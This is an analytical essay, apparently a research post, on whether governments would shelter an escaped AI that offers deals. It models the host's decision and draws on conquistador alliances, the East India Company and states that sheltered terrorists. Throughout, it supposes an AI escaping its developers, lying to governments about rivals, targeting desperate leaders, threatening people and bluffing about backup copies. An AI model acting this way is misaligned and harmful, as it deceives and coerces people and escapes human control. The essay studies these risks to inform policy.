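Redwood Research's proposal is meant for weak systems, with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It warns that a powerful AI with unlimited wants would ignore the offer and try to take over. An AI with easily satisfied wants would be a better partner. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a middle range in which an AI is capable enough to try to seize power but can't be sure of success, and might cooperate if given the option. A government would have to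 work out which kind of AI it was dealing with, even though one with unlimited wants would claim to have modest ones.

Shelter could also weaken the AI's reasons to keep its promises. An AI with a 1 percent chance of success in hiding might have a much better chance after five years on a national supercomputer. It would then no longer benefit from keeping a promise it had made sincerely. If it had retrained itself, the new version might not share its goals or feel bound by its deals. Redwood Research doubts that an AI could easily pass on its own goals if its developer had failed to give it the intended ones.

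AI systems may one day be able to use technical means to bind themselves to their commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that commits to erasing private information people reveal to it. It also warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that could prove to a host government that it would keep its promises could presumably also prove that it would carry out its threats.

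For now, a host government can believe only the parts of the offer that it can test and use immediately. If it valued the deal for anything more, it would be relying on the AI's goodwill.

### When accepting looks better than refusing

A government may prefer even a bad bargain with the AI to letting a rival make the deal. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much the decision depends on this concern about rivals.

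A state must decide whether to host the AI. With probability p, a sheltered AI later turns on everyone, and every state loses L, whichever one hosted it. Otherwise the host gains G. A rival accepts the AI's offer with probability q, and if it hosts the AI successfully, a state that refused falls behind and loses D.

Accepting is worth (1 − p)G − pL. Refusing costs nothing if everyone else refuses too. If a rival accepts, the state that refused still faces the catastrophe with probability p and otherwise falls behind, so refusing is worth −q[pL + (1 − p)D]. Accepting pays when

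(1 − p)(G + qD) > (1 − q)pL

The left side is what the host gains, or avoids losing, when the AI behaves. The right side is the extra risk of catastrophe from accepting. This extra risk shrinks as q rises, because a rival is more likely to create the same risk even if the host refuses.

If p = 0.3, L = 100 and G = D = 10, accepting is worth −23, which is far worse than the outcome when every state refuses. But refusing is worth −37q, where q is the chance that a rival accepts, so a state does better to accept if it thinks q is above about 0.62.

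If two such states face each other, each should do whatever it expects the other to do. Neither loses anything if both refuse, but each expects to lose 23 if both accept. Once both have accepted, neither can do better by changing its mind alone. Political scientists call this a stag hunt. Fearon thinks a small number of states should find it easy to solve by talking, since they all prefer the same outcome.

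A government that had secretly accepted the AI's offer would claim to have refused, so other governments would want proof. To confuse the discussion, the AI would tell each government that another was about to accept, whether or not this was true. A sensible leader should therefore ignore the claim. Fearon proves something similar about announcements between states in a crisis when there is no penalty for lying. A satellite photograph of a rival's new data centre would be harder to ignore, whether it was real or a good forgery.

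| Change to the example | The state accepts if it puts q above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Chance of catastrophe (p) falls to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of catastrophe rises to 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Falling behind a rival costs 50 | 0.35 |
| Even with no host, the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe | 0.48 |
| Retaliation costs the host 5 on average | 0.76 |
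| Retaliation costs the host 14 or more on average | It never accepts |

A state's beliefs about the AI matter as much as its beliefs about rivals. If p is below about 0.09, a state accepts even when it is sure that nobody else will. Nobody knows how to measure p, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Shulman worries that officials who care only about outpacing rival countries will prefer experts who play down the danger. An AI looking for a host state could help those officials find such experts.

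Several of the model's assumptions favour acceptance. It assumes the danger is the same whether one state or two host the AI. If a second host gave the AI enough extra chips and protection to raise the danger from 30 to 43 percent, a state would refuse even if it were certain its rival had accepted. The model also leaves out other choices, such as refusing and warning everyone, which would lower q, or taking the first gifts and then handing the AI over. Finally, it assumes that a large enough gain could offset the catastrophe. A government that regarded extinction as worse than any defeat would accept only if it were sure a rival would.

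### The ruler's own odds

The model treats the state as a single decision-maker, but a ruler may stand to lose much more from refusing than the country does.

Powell shows how this can lead to war. A ruling faction must choose between a settlement that is better for the country and a war that destroys part of the country's wealth. Either way, it must give the opposition a minimum share. If winning the war would make the faction more likely to stay in power, it may prefer war and a large share of a poorer country. The opposition would be better off promising the faction the same share in peacetime, but it wouldn't have to keep that promise after taking office. In Powell's example, a state with no factions would choose peace.

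The same can happen with an escaped AI. Suppose a ruler has a 20 percent chance of holding on to power alone and an 80 percent chance with the AI's help, provided that the AI doesn't turn on everyone. If p, the chance that it does, is 0.3, accepting gives the ruler a 56 percent chance (0.7 × 0.8). A ruler who cared only about staying in power would accept, even if no rival was interested and the country could expect to lose 23. A ruler with a 95 percent chance of staying in power without the AI would refuse, because the risk of catastrophe would reduce that chance to 70 percent at best.

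Real rulers presumably care about other things too, but a ruler who expects to be shot after a coup may not see much difference between losing power and a general catastrophe. A leader about to lose a war could feel the same way, and a general planning the coup might take the offer before he was in government. Threats against individual leaders, which Shulman includes in the AI's bargaining, would work similarly, since someone who will die today unless he agrees has little to gain from protecting the national interest.

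An AI can choose whom to approach, and it would do well to look for leaders in trouble. Its offer could therefore be accepted even if the average government would be too cautious to take it.

### Why most governments would probably refuse

Most rulers aren't about to fall, and their wish to keep power gives them a reason to refuse. A secure ruler has little to gain from an AI with its own data centres and income and detailed knowledge of his secrets. Autocrats especially try to stop anyone else from building an independent base of power. Powell cites research on authoritarian elites who pass up investments that would benefit the country because they would also make it easier for the opposition to depose them. An escaped AI might bring more wealth than any of those investments, but it would be much harder to control than a domestic opposition.

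Patel's objection is also stronger than Shulman's reply suggests. By the time the AI makes its offer, it has already escaped from its developers, who understood it better than the new host would. A leader may decide that an AI that escaped from one owner will escape from the next, even if he has no theory of commitment problems and doesn't believe in any particular probability of catastrophe.

A government might also refuse because sheltering the AI could provoke an attack. Other states would see the host as a rising rival whose promises they couldn't trust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a serious risk of a pre-emptive war before any one state develops superintelligence, and a country that took in a powerful AI from abroad would be about as alarming as one that built its own.

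Powell describes another motive for attack, the cost of staying on guard. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union indefinitely, the expense might force it to consider starting a war at the best available moment. The United States never started that war, and the enemies of a state hosting an escaped AI might also consider war without starting one. But most potential hosts would be far easier to attack than the Soviet Union. In the model, retaliation doesn't have to be certain or ruinous, because an average loss of 14 is enough to make refusal the better choice whatever a rival does.

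A host might hope to become too dangerous to attack before anyone acted. Shulman thinks an AI's allies could do this quickly. He cites the American invasions of Iraq, where he recalls a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1, largely because American weapons were smarter and better aimed. But factories take time to build, and until they were running, the host would have new enemies and little added protection.

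The threat of retaliation should work best on countries such as Malaysia, which have large data centres, valuable trade and no nuclear weapons. It should work much less well on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has already lost most of the trade that other states could threaten to cut off.

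## What happened to local powers that allied with foreign conquerors?

Long before AI, many rulers had to decide whether to help armed strangers who might later turn on them. Shulman draws on this history too, but the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the argument most fully in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its victims'. An AI might therefore try to take over long before it was stronger than all of humanity, because it could get some people to fight the others.

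### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting, and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although his enemies had more cannon in several battles. All three relied on local allies and had trouble with their own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his that had come to arrest him.

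Kokotajlo doubts that better equipment fully explains the conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for a century, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans.

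*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk, describes conquest as mainly persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to beat everyone at once. Applied to AI, this suggests a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers are in charge by the time the war is won.

Three famous successes may be unrepresentative. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. His reply to the charge of cherry-picking is that the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell. That is a fair answer about the Americas, but it doesn't show how often small forces fail elsewhere.

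### Disease and weapons

Most of the argument under the essay was about disease. Matthew Barnett, one of its critics, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had destroyed American societies and that European tactics had little to do with it. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Barnett answered that a society with such losses keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

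Barnett and Kokotajlo came closest to settling the matter when they asked whether disease had brought the Spaniards their allies. In Mexico, it can't have brought them Tlaxcala, their most important ally, because Cortés made that alliance before the smallpox epidemic, which Lumen Learning dates to 1520–1521. Peru supports Barnett better, since an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir and led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease didn't help Afonso, but he was taking ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books, though he probably should have kept it for Peru.

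Another reader quoted a military historian who thought that steel, horses, disciplined infantry or disease would each probably have been enough for the Spaniards to win, and that a Roman legion could have done the same if it had been able to cross the ocean. If he is right, the Spanish advantage was enormous, and we can learn little from the conquest about an AI that is only slightly ahead. However, Cortés came close to losing his whole force several times, and many of his men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Better weapons help to explain why the Spaniards won battles, but not why so many Mexicans fought on their side.

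### Why Tlaxcala joined Cortés

Many historians now look to local politics to explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a reader cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on how Mexico's many mutually hostile peoples sought allies against one another, and especially against the strongest local power. They saw the Spaniards as useful allies in an existing conflict. *Invasion of Mexico*, from the University of Texas Libraries, goes further. It treats the conquistadors as the pretext for indigenous communities to challenge the Aztecs, and credits those communities with the result.

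Tlaxcala was the most important of these communities. It was an independent state, completely surrounded by Aztec lands, and it allied with Cortés in 1519. Kokotajlo's summary wrongly describes it as a city that was considering rebellion and joined Cortés after he fled the Aztec capital in 1520. According to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, it was a confederation of four republics with about 150,000 people, and it had never yielded despite an Aztec blockade. Other estimates of its population are twice as high.

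The Tlaxcalans first attacked the Spaniards. Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes about two weeks of fighting, in which Spanish cavalry and weapons forced the Tlaxcalan army to retreat. The Tlaxcalan council then debated whether to go on fighting and chose an alliance. Cortés already wanted one because he had heard that the Tlaxcalans were deadly enemies of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma. According to Mexico News Daily, the Tlaxcalans had to accept Catholicism and the Spanish king's authority, but they would keep a separate identity and receive privileges that other native peoples would not. They supplied thousands of warriors, as well as food, porters and guides.

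The alliance faced its hardest test in July 1520, when Cortés fought his way out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala. This is the closest the story comes to a haven, because the Tlaxcalans sheltered a badly weakened force that they could probably have destroyed. Destroying it would have left them to face the Aztecs alone, after openly helping the Aztecs' enemies.

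According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies for the final assault, which began in May 1521. By those figures, Spaniards were about 1 percent of the army at most. If a quarter of Tlaxcala's people were men of fighting age, it had between 37,500 and 75,000 of them, depending on the population estimate, which is too few to account for all the allies. Other allies came from cities that had been part of the Aztec system. Ixtlilxochitl, a nobleman of Texcoco, helped Cortés in the siege and ruled his city in Spain's name until he died in 1531.

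Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521.

### What the Tlaxcalans got for it

Spain kept some of its promises, but the Tlaxcalans had to keep petitioning. In 1535, Charles V granted Tlaxcala the title of city. In 1552, its council resolved to send a delegation to Spain to tell him about its troubles, and commissioned a painting of the conquest for the delegation to bring. This painting, the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, is one of the main native records of the alliance, though it should be read as a petition from people who had every reason to emphasise their own part in the victory. According to University of Texas Libraries, a related document contains a request that the Crown exempt Tlaxcala from tribute in return for its military help. The Tlaxcalans especially wanted protection from the encomienda, a system that gave Spanish settlers the right to native labour.

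The Tlaxcalans kept their own government and many of their customs, and some noble families did very well. Marshall describes how generations of the Salazar family used their Tlaxcalan ancestry to get university degrees and places in the clergy. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes royal concessions to the Tlaxcalans in documents dated 1732 to 1808. Tlaxcala was therefore still benefiting from the alliance almost three centuries later, shortly before Spain lost Mexico in 1821.

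It is harder to say how much of this Tlaxcala owed to the alliance. Marshall also notes that some native lords who had fought against the Spaniards stayed in power and governed much as before, because native governments collected the tribute and kept order at no cost to the royal treasury. Tlaxcala's real gain was the difference between its treatment and theirs, which was smaller than a list of its privileges suggests. The alliance also could not protect Tlaxcala from smallpox. The epidemic of 1520 killed Maxixcatzin, one of the rulers who had done most to bring the alliance about.

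### The East India Company's allies

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, conquered much of India with the help of Indian rulers. In 1783, a French commander named Bussy hoped to unite the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore against it. Gandhi's *Modern South India* recounts that Bussy instead found the other two allied to destroy Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, and said this suited the English marvellously. The Marathas and Hyderabad later fought on the Company's side in the Third Mysore War of 1790–92.

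Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, studied the negotiations before the war and argue that Indian rulers who allied with the Company were pursuing their own interests sensibly, though historians have usually called them short-sighted. Pitt's India Act of 1784 had limited the Company's freedom to start unprovoked wars, and they argue that its behaviour then changed and its promises became more believable. Their earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), argues that the Company's military strength alone could have driven its rivals to unite, but that they didn't because Indian rulers could trust the Company's commitments more than one another's. Roy (2013), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, puts more emphasis on how the Company turned economic power into military power. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since an ally that can pay its soldiers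 is also more valuable.

The allies fared differently after that. In 1798 Hyderabad accepted a type of treaty that required a ruler to pay for Company troops near his capital, give up his own standing army and let a British official supervise his diplomacy. Its dynasty kept the throne until 1948. The Marathas fought the Company again and lost most of what they had by 1818, 26 years after helping it defeat Mysore. Parliament's limits on the Company had made it a safer partner for one war but did not stop it from conquering India.

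### Did the allies make a mistake?

Tlaxcala's decision to ally with Cortés looks reasonable given what its leaders knew. They had lived under an Aztec blockade, and two weeks of fighting had shown them what the Spaniards could do. They couldn't know how many more Spaniards would come or what smallpox would do. There was also no united Mexican resistance for them to join. If they had refused, Cortés could have looked for help among the Aztecs' other enemies.

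It isn't clear that refusing to ally with the conquerors would have saved these local powers. The essay *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* suggests that Cortés attacked early because he was afraid another European would get there first. The Aztecs might have beaten him, but in the long run they had no realistic chance against determined European colonisation. On that view, destroying Cortés in 1520 would have delayed colonisation. The delay could have been very valuable, though. Inca forces became better at fighting cavalry once they were used to horses, but by then they had lost most of their strength.

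The Indian rulers had more information and made much the same choice. Each compared the foreigners with a neighbour he already feared, and often preferred the foreigners. Together, these sensible decisions brought nearly all of the rulers under foreign rule, and a coalition against an escaped AI would have to worry about the same outcome.

Changing sides later was difficult. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He still couldn't retake the capital, his followers began to leave, and he gave up. A government that planned to use an AI for a few years and then get rid of it could end up in his position.

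### Where the comparison breaks down

An escaped AI would at first lack an important advantage that Cortés had, the support of a home country. Spain could send him men, horses and gunpowder, and his claim to speak for a distant empire helped him get a hearing. The AI would also start out running on machines that its host could switch off. Tlaxcala had that kind of power over the Spaniards only briefly, after they fled Tenochtitlan. A host government would have it from the first day, though the AI could bluff about having copies elsewhere, much as Cortés claimed to represent the king even though the king's governor had ordered his arrest.

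Later, the host would be worse off than Tlaxcala. The Spaniards wanted subjects, tribute and soldiers, so they needed living people and local governments to manage them. Tlaxcalans went on to help Spain expand to the north and south. An AI with enough robots might need none of this, and the commitment problem would then be much worse than in 1519. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* raises the hope that AIs might keep their promises in order to protect their reputations, as it suggests the Spaniards did. This could work while an AI was still looking for new hosts, but it would give a host little protection afterward.

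The allies could also appeal to an authority above the conqueror. Tlaxcala petitioned the Spanish king over the heads of his officials in Mexico, and the British Parliament could punish the East India Company. These authorities were distant and often unhelpful, but they were much of the reason the conquerors' promises had any value. A government sheltering an escaped AI would have no such authority to appeal to if the AI broke its promises.

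Finally, today's governments know how these conquests ended, and that could help them. The Dutch warned Japan about the American fleet that came to force open its ports in the 1850s, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from the Americans. Japan modernised and avoided conquest. If Kokotajlo is right that experience gave the conquistadors much of their advantage, today's governments have an advantage that Moctezuma lacked, unless the AI is clever enough not to need experience. But the Indian rulers weren't naive about the Company, and they still helped it. A frightened government could also conclude from the history of Tlaxcala and Hyderabad that, if somebody is going to help the conqueror, it would do better to be among the first.

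## Why have states sheltered terrorist groups, and what made them stop?

Governments have taken in dangerous outsiders more recently than the conquests of Mexico and India. Over the past half-century, many have given terrorist groups money, weapons or a place to live, knowing that the groups' enemies might retaliate. Other states have tried to make these governments stop, with mixed results.

### What a government gains

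*Deadly Connections* (2005), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, identifies three motives in its chapter *Why do states support terrorism?* A group can serve a state's strategic interests, for instance by hurting a stronger neighbour. Its ideology may appeal to the state's leaders, or supporting it may make those leaders more secure at home. States have helped terrorists for these reasons even though most people detest terrorists' methods, terrorists seldom win, and their victims may punish whoever helps them.

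A sponsor's motive affects how it responds to pressure. Byman thinks a government seeking an advantage over its neighbours may stop once the consequences become too severe. One that wants to spread its beliefs is harder to stop, and threats may even lead it to increase its support.

But motives can overlap. Harnisch and Kirchner studied Syria's alliances with two Palestinian groups, the Abu Nidal Organization and Hamas, and with the Kurdish PKK, which fought Turkey. They found that threats both at home and abroad pushed Syria into these alliances. They also considered why states so often keep such support secret. A state that opposes its enemies openly risks retaliation and a loss of legitimacy.

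The backward country in Shulman's bargain would be a strategic sponsor, which is mildly encouraging, because other states could hope to increase the penalties until it stopped sheltering the AI. But the penalties would have to outweigh the benefits of the AI's help, and the AI would be offering an industrial revolution, which is far more than any terrorist group has offered its host.

### Active help and deliberate inaction

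A state can help a terrorist group a great deal by doing nothing to stop it. Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, defines active sponsorship as a regime's deliberate decision to assist a group, often with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A passive sponsor gives no direct help but knowingly lets the group raise money, recruit or live in the country, even though the state could stop this or has chosen not to develop the ability to.

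Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, divides active and passive sponsorship further. A few active sponsors control a group, as Syria did with al-Sa'iqa, which it created to undermine the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. More often, an active sponsor coordinates with a group that has its own plans, or stays in contact in case the group becomes useful. A passive sponsor may tolerate a group because it wants the group to succeed, have little interest in stopping it, or be unable to do so. Lebanon's army, for example, was too weak to suppress Hizballah.

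Byman's 2005 definition excluded governments that didn't know about a group or tried and failed to stop it. This narrower definition is more useful for deciding whom to threaten, since punishment can't make a government act on something it doesn't know about. But a government's incapacity can be a choice. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia had no system for regulating finance and didn't supervise its charities, some of whose money reached al-Qaeda. Similarly, a country that never requires data centres to identify their customers could truthfully say it didn't know an escaped AI was renting chips there.

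Officials in the same government may disagree about whether to shelter a group. Some observers believed that officers in Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, had relationships with jihadist groups without the leadership's approval. Similarly, a president might not know that one of his agencies was protecting an escaped AI, and so could honestly deny hosting it.

Friendly democracies have been passive sponsors too. For almost two decades, the Irish Republican Army, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, got most of its weapons from the United States. Many Irish-Americans sympathised with its aims, the group posed no threat to Americans, and inaction did Washington little harm. Byman finds some combination of these three conditions in all his cases. Governments that leave criminal hackers alone often face no threat from them and suffer little for their inaction.

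British complaints gradually made it harder for the United States to tolerate the IRA's activities there, especially after Margaret Thatcher made the matter a priority. The United States denied visas to IRA spokesmen, arrested gun-runners and tightened its extradition treaty. By the mid-1980s the large-scale arms trade had collapsed. This helped push the IRA towards Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, which actively sponsored it.

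Saudi Arabia turned against al-Qaeda mainly because the group attacked inside the kingdom. American pressure after September 2001 made the government less tolerant of al-Qaeda, but it cracked down in earnest only after the bombings of May 2003, which killed 34 people in the country. An escaped AI that understood this history would take care not to harm its host.

### Sudan, 1996

Osama bin Laden moved to Sudan in 1991 under a bargain with Hassan al-Turabi, the leading Islamist behind its government. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* (2004), bin Laden kept his side of it by building a highway from Khartoum to the Red Sea coast. Al-Qaeda members used jobs in his companies as cover for buying weapons and explosives.

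The United States named Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, which brought economic sanctions, but Sudan held out. In June 1995, men sheltered by Sudan and helped by bin Laden tried to assassinate the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in April 1996. Several of Sudan's neighbours were also pressing it to stop sheltering their enemies. This pressure came while supporters of President Omar al-Bashir were displacing Turabi's in the government.

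Sudanese officials had begun asking in February 1996 what they could do to ease the pressure. The 9/11 Commission's *Diplomacy*, a staff paper that Byman helped to research, describes what followed. American officials gave Sudan eight demands, and the only one about bin Laden was for information about his contacts. Sudan offered to expel him to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him, but they refused. The United States had no indictment against him and didn't ask for custody. Former Sudanese officials later claimed they had offered him to the Americans, but the Commission's staff found no reliable evidence for this.

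On 19 May 1996 bin Laden flew to Afghanistan. Sudan told the United States about two days later.

The expulsion hurt bin Laden badly. Sudan's government reportedly seized everything he owned there, and some of his followers left al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission thinks losing Sudan was a large part of why al-Qaeda carried out no major operation of its own until August 1998, when it bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. But the pressure on Sudan had only moved him to Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda recovered.

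Sudan gained less from bin Laden's departure than it might have hoped. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden’s Years in Sudan*, he said as he boarded the plane, "I will leave, but you won't solve your problems with the Americans." The United States imposed further economic sanctions a year later. In 2008 Sudan was still on the list of state sponsors, although the American government also called it a "strong partner" against terrorism. Byman criticises the list because a country is either on it or off it, so a host that cooperates halfway gets no credit.

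### Libya, 1999

Libya resisted for longer, then accepted a more limited demand. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in 1991, but Gaddafi refused to surrender them. In 1992 the Security Council cut Libya's air links and banned arms sales to it. In 1993 it froze some Libyan assets abroad and banned the sale of certain oil equipment to Libya. It never banned the purchase of Libyan oil, the country's main source of income.

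Britain and the United States broke the deadlock in 1998 by agreeing to a compromise that let Scottish judges hear the case in the Netherlands. Libya delivered the two men in April 1999, and the Council immediately suspended its sanctions. The judges convicted one man and acquitted the other in 2001. The Council lifted the sanctions permanently in 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to compensate the families.

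Seven years passed between the first sanctions and the handover. It probably helped that Libya had a clearer offer than Sudan ever did. The demand was specific, Gaddafi could meet it without giving up power, and sanctions relief followed at once.

The two men Libya surrendered were its own citizens, one of them an intelligence officer, rather than members of a foreign group. A government may find its own agents harder to surrender than foreigners because they know its secrets, so Libya's decision to hand them over is more impressive. But losing the two men did not weaken Libya's army, whereas a host that gave up an escaped AI might lose its best weapon.

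Force had worked less well. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, but Byman argues that the strikes did little damage to terrorists and made Gaddafi more determined to support them. The Lockerbie bombing came less than three years later.

### The Taliban, 1998–2001

The Taliban, who captured Kabul in September 1996 and ruled most of Afghanistan, thought they could manage bin Laden. He promised to be discreet, then gave an inflammatory interview to CNN in March 1997. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, moved him to Kandahar, probably to control him more easily. In April 1998 the Taliban told an American envoy that they did not control him and that he was no threat to the United States.

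In the summer of 1998, the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki, used threats and possibly bribes to get the Taliban to promise to hand over Osama bin Laden. After the embassy bombings in August, the United States fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan. In September the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, broke the promise and denounced the Saudi government to Turki's face. The Saudis cut off official aid and expelled the Taliban's representatives.

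Byman thinks the missiles made bin Laden a hero and made the Taliban feel more committed to him. The order of events is consistent with his view, but the 9/11 Commission's staff also report that diplomatic pressure may have peaked in the weeks after Omar's refusal. American intelligence picked up arguments among the Taliban and their Pakistani supporters about whether bin Laden could stay, and he reportedly considered leaving. The strikes may have frightened some Taliban while strengthening Omar's resolve. Omar later executed several subordinates who opposed his support for bin Laden.

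On 15 October 1999 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1267, which gave the Taliban until 14 November to hand Usama bin Laden over to a country that would bring him to justice (United Nations, *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden*, 1999). If the Taliban missed the deadline, all states had to freeze its funds and refuse to let Taliban aircraft land or take off, except for humanitarian flights and pilgrimages. Malaysia's delegate expected ordinary Afghans to suffer and supported the resolution "with a heavy heart".

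At the end of that year, the Taliban's ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. In December 2000 the Council responded with Resolution 1333, which banned arms sales to the Taliban, closed their offices abroad and tightened limits on flights and travel (Arms Control Association, *UN Passes Arms Embargo Against Taliban*, 2001). This time the Council was divided. *Tough Sanctions Imposed* (Crossette, 2000) reports that China and Malaysia abstained and that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, barely concealed his displeasure.

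Neither resolution had any visible effect. Omar didn't care about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims, so he had little to lose from isolation. The Taliban also had Pakistan's support, because its army wanted a friendly Afghanistan in case of war with India, and bin Laden's camps were training fighters for Kashmir, which both countries claim. In June 1999 President Clinton suggested that Pakistan use its control over the Taliban's oil supplies and their access to the port of Karachi to put pressure on them. Pakistan asked Omar to get rid of bin Laden but never threatened to cut off its help, and its military aid continued despite the embargo.

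Even the formal steps to enforce the sanctions came slowly. According to the United Nations' list of Council decisions, the Council did not ask for a body to monitor the sanctions until 30 July 2001, six weeks before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington.

On 10 September 2001, American officials agreed on a strategy that would start by sending the Taliban another envoy and seek to overthrow them only if other pressure failed. They expected it to take about three years. The United States went to war within a month of the attacks, and the Taliban lost power by December. Bin Laden escaped, and American forces did not kill him until 2011, in Pakistan.

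In a February 2020 agreement with the United States, the Taliban made a new promise not to let al-Qaeda use Afghan soil to threaten America or its allies. They retook Kabul in August 2021. On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, at a house in the city. The United States said senior Taliban figures had known he was there, which the Taliban denied.

If the American account is right, the Taliban broke the promise within a year of returning to power. They did so despite a very clear warning, since they had lost their government and fought for two decades after sheltering al-Qaeda the first time. But letting one man live quietly in a private house is different from hosting a network of training camps.

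### Can a haven make a group easier to destroy?

Havens have a more mixed effect on terrorist groups than these cases suggest. In *A blessing or a curse?*, Carter (2012) statistically compared groups with and without state sponsors, distinguishing groups destroyed by force by the state they attacked from those that ended for internal reasons. Money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together, but a sponsor that also provided a safe haven increased the risk that the target state would eliminate the group.

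Carter's explanation is that host governments inform on the groups they shelter. A host usually knows where the group is. If it fears a foreign raid on its territory, it can pass information to the state the group targets and let that state deal with the group. This lets the host avoid publicly abandoning the group and angering the group's supporters at home.

Two manhunts in the 1990s show that host states vary in how reliably they help capture terrorists. In 1995 Pakistani officials worked with the United States to catch Ramzi Yousef, who had led the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center. A year later the United States asked Qatar's ruler to help seize Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was living there and would later plan the attacks of September 2001. Qatari officials first said they had him under surveillance, then said he had disappeared. The 9/11 Commission's staff could not establish whether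 anyone had warned him.

Arsenault and Bacon (2014) argue in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* that physical havens help groups last longer and make them more dangerous. This seems to contradict Carter, but both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group without a haven has a 10 percent chance each year of falling apart and a 3 percent chance that its enemies destroy it. It will last 7.7 years on average. If a haven cuts the risk of falling apart to 4 percent but doubles the risk of destruction by enemies to 6 percent, the average rises to ten years.

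Carter's result may also partly reflect which groups states decide to attack. A target state will try hardest to destroy the most dangerous groups, and these may be the ones hosts most want to shelter. Some attacks that seem to result from the haven would then have happened without it. The statistics also describe groups of people, whose leaders can be captured if a host reveals a hidden camp. A host that reveals a data centre may expose only one copy of an AI.

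### The law after September 2001

Resolutions 1267 and 1333 dealt with one host. On 28 September 2001 the Security Council went further with Resolution 1373, which obliges every member of the United Nations to deny safe haven to anyone who finances, plans, supports or commits terrorist acts, freeze their funds and bring them to justice. The Council also set up a committee to check whether states complied. But it did not define terrorism or authorise states to invade a country that broke the rules.

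States have a duty to deny haven to terrorist groups, but a host is not responsible for everything a group does. Under the law of state responsibility, a private group's act generally counts as a state's own if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for every abuse by Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and trained, because it did not have effective control of their operations. The court still found that arming and training them was unlawful. A host can also be responsible for its own failure to act, since a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other countries' rights.

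Proving that a state was responsible is often the harder problem. In June 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 Americans at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia. American investigators found strong evidence against Iranian officials, but Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the 9/11 Commission that this was not the same as proving the Iranian government responsible. The indictment, issued five years after the bombing, charged no Iranians.

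Some states claim a right to use force without proving that the host state was responsible for an attack. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack. The United States and several other countries argue that a victim may therefore strike a group inside another state if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The force must still be necessary and proportionate. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

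The best argument for the doctrine is that a right of self-defence means little if an attacker can escape it by crossing a border. But the Charter contains no such test, and countries including Mexico and Brazil have objected that the doctrine weakens the ban on force. The state that wants to attack would also usually decide that the host was unwilling, and only militarily strong states could make much use of the right.

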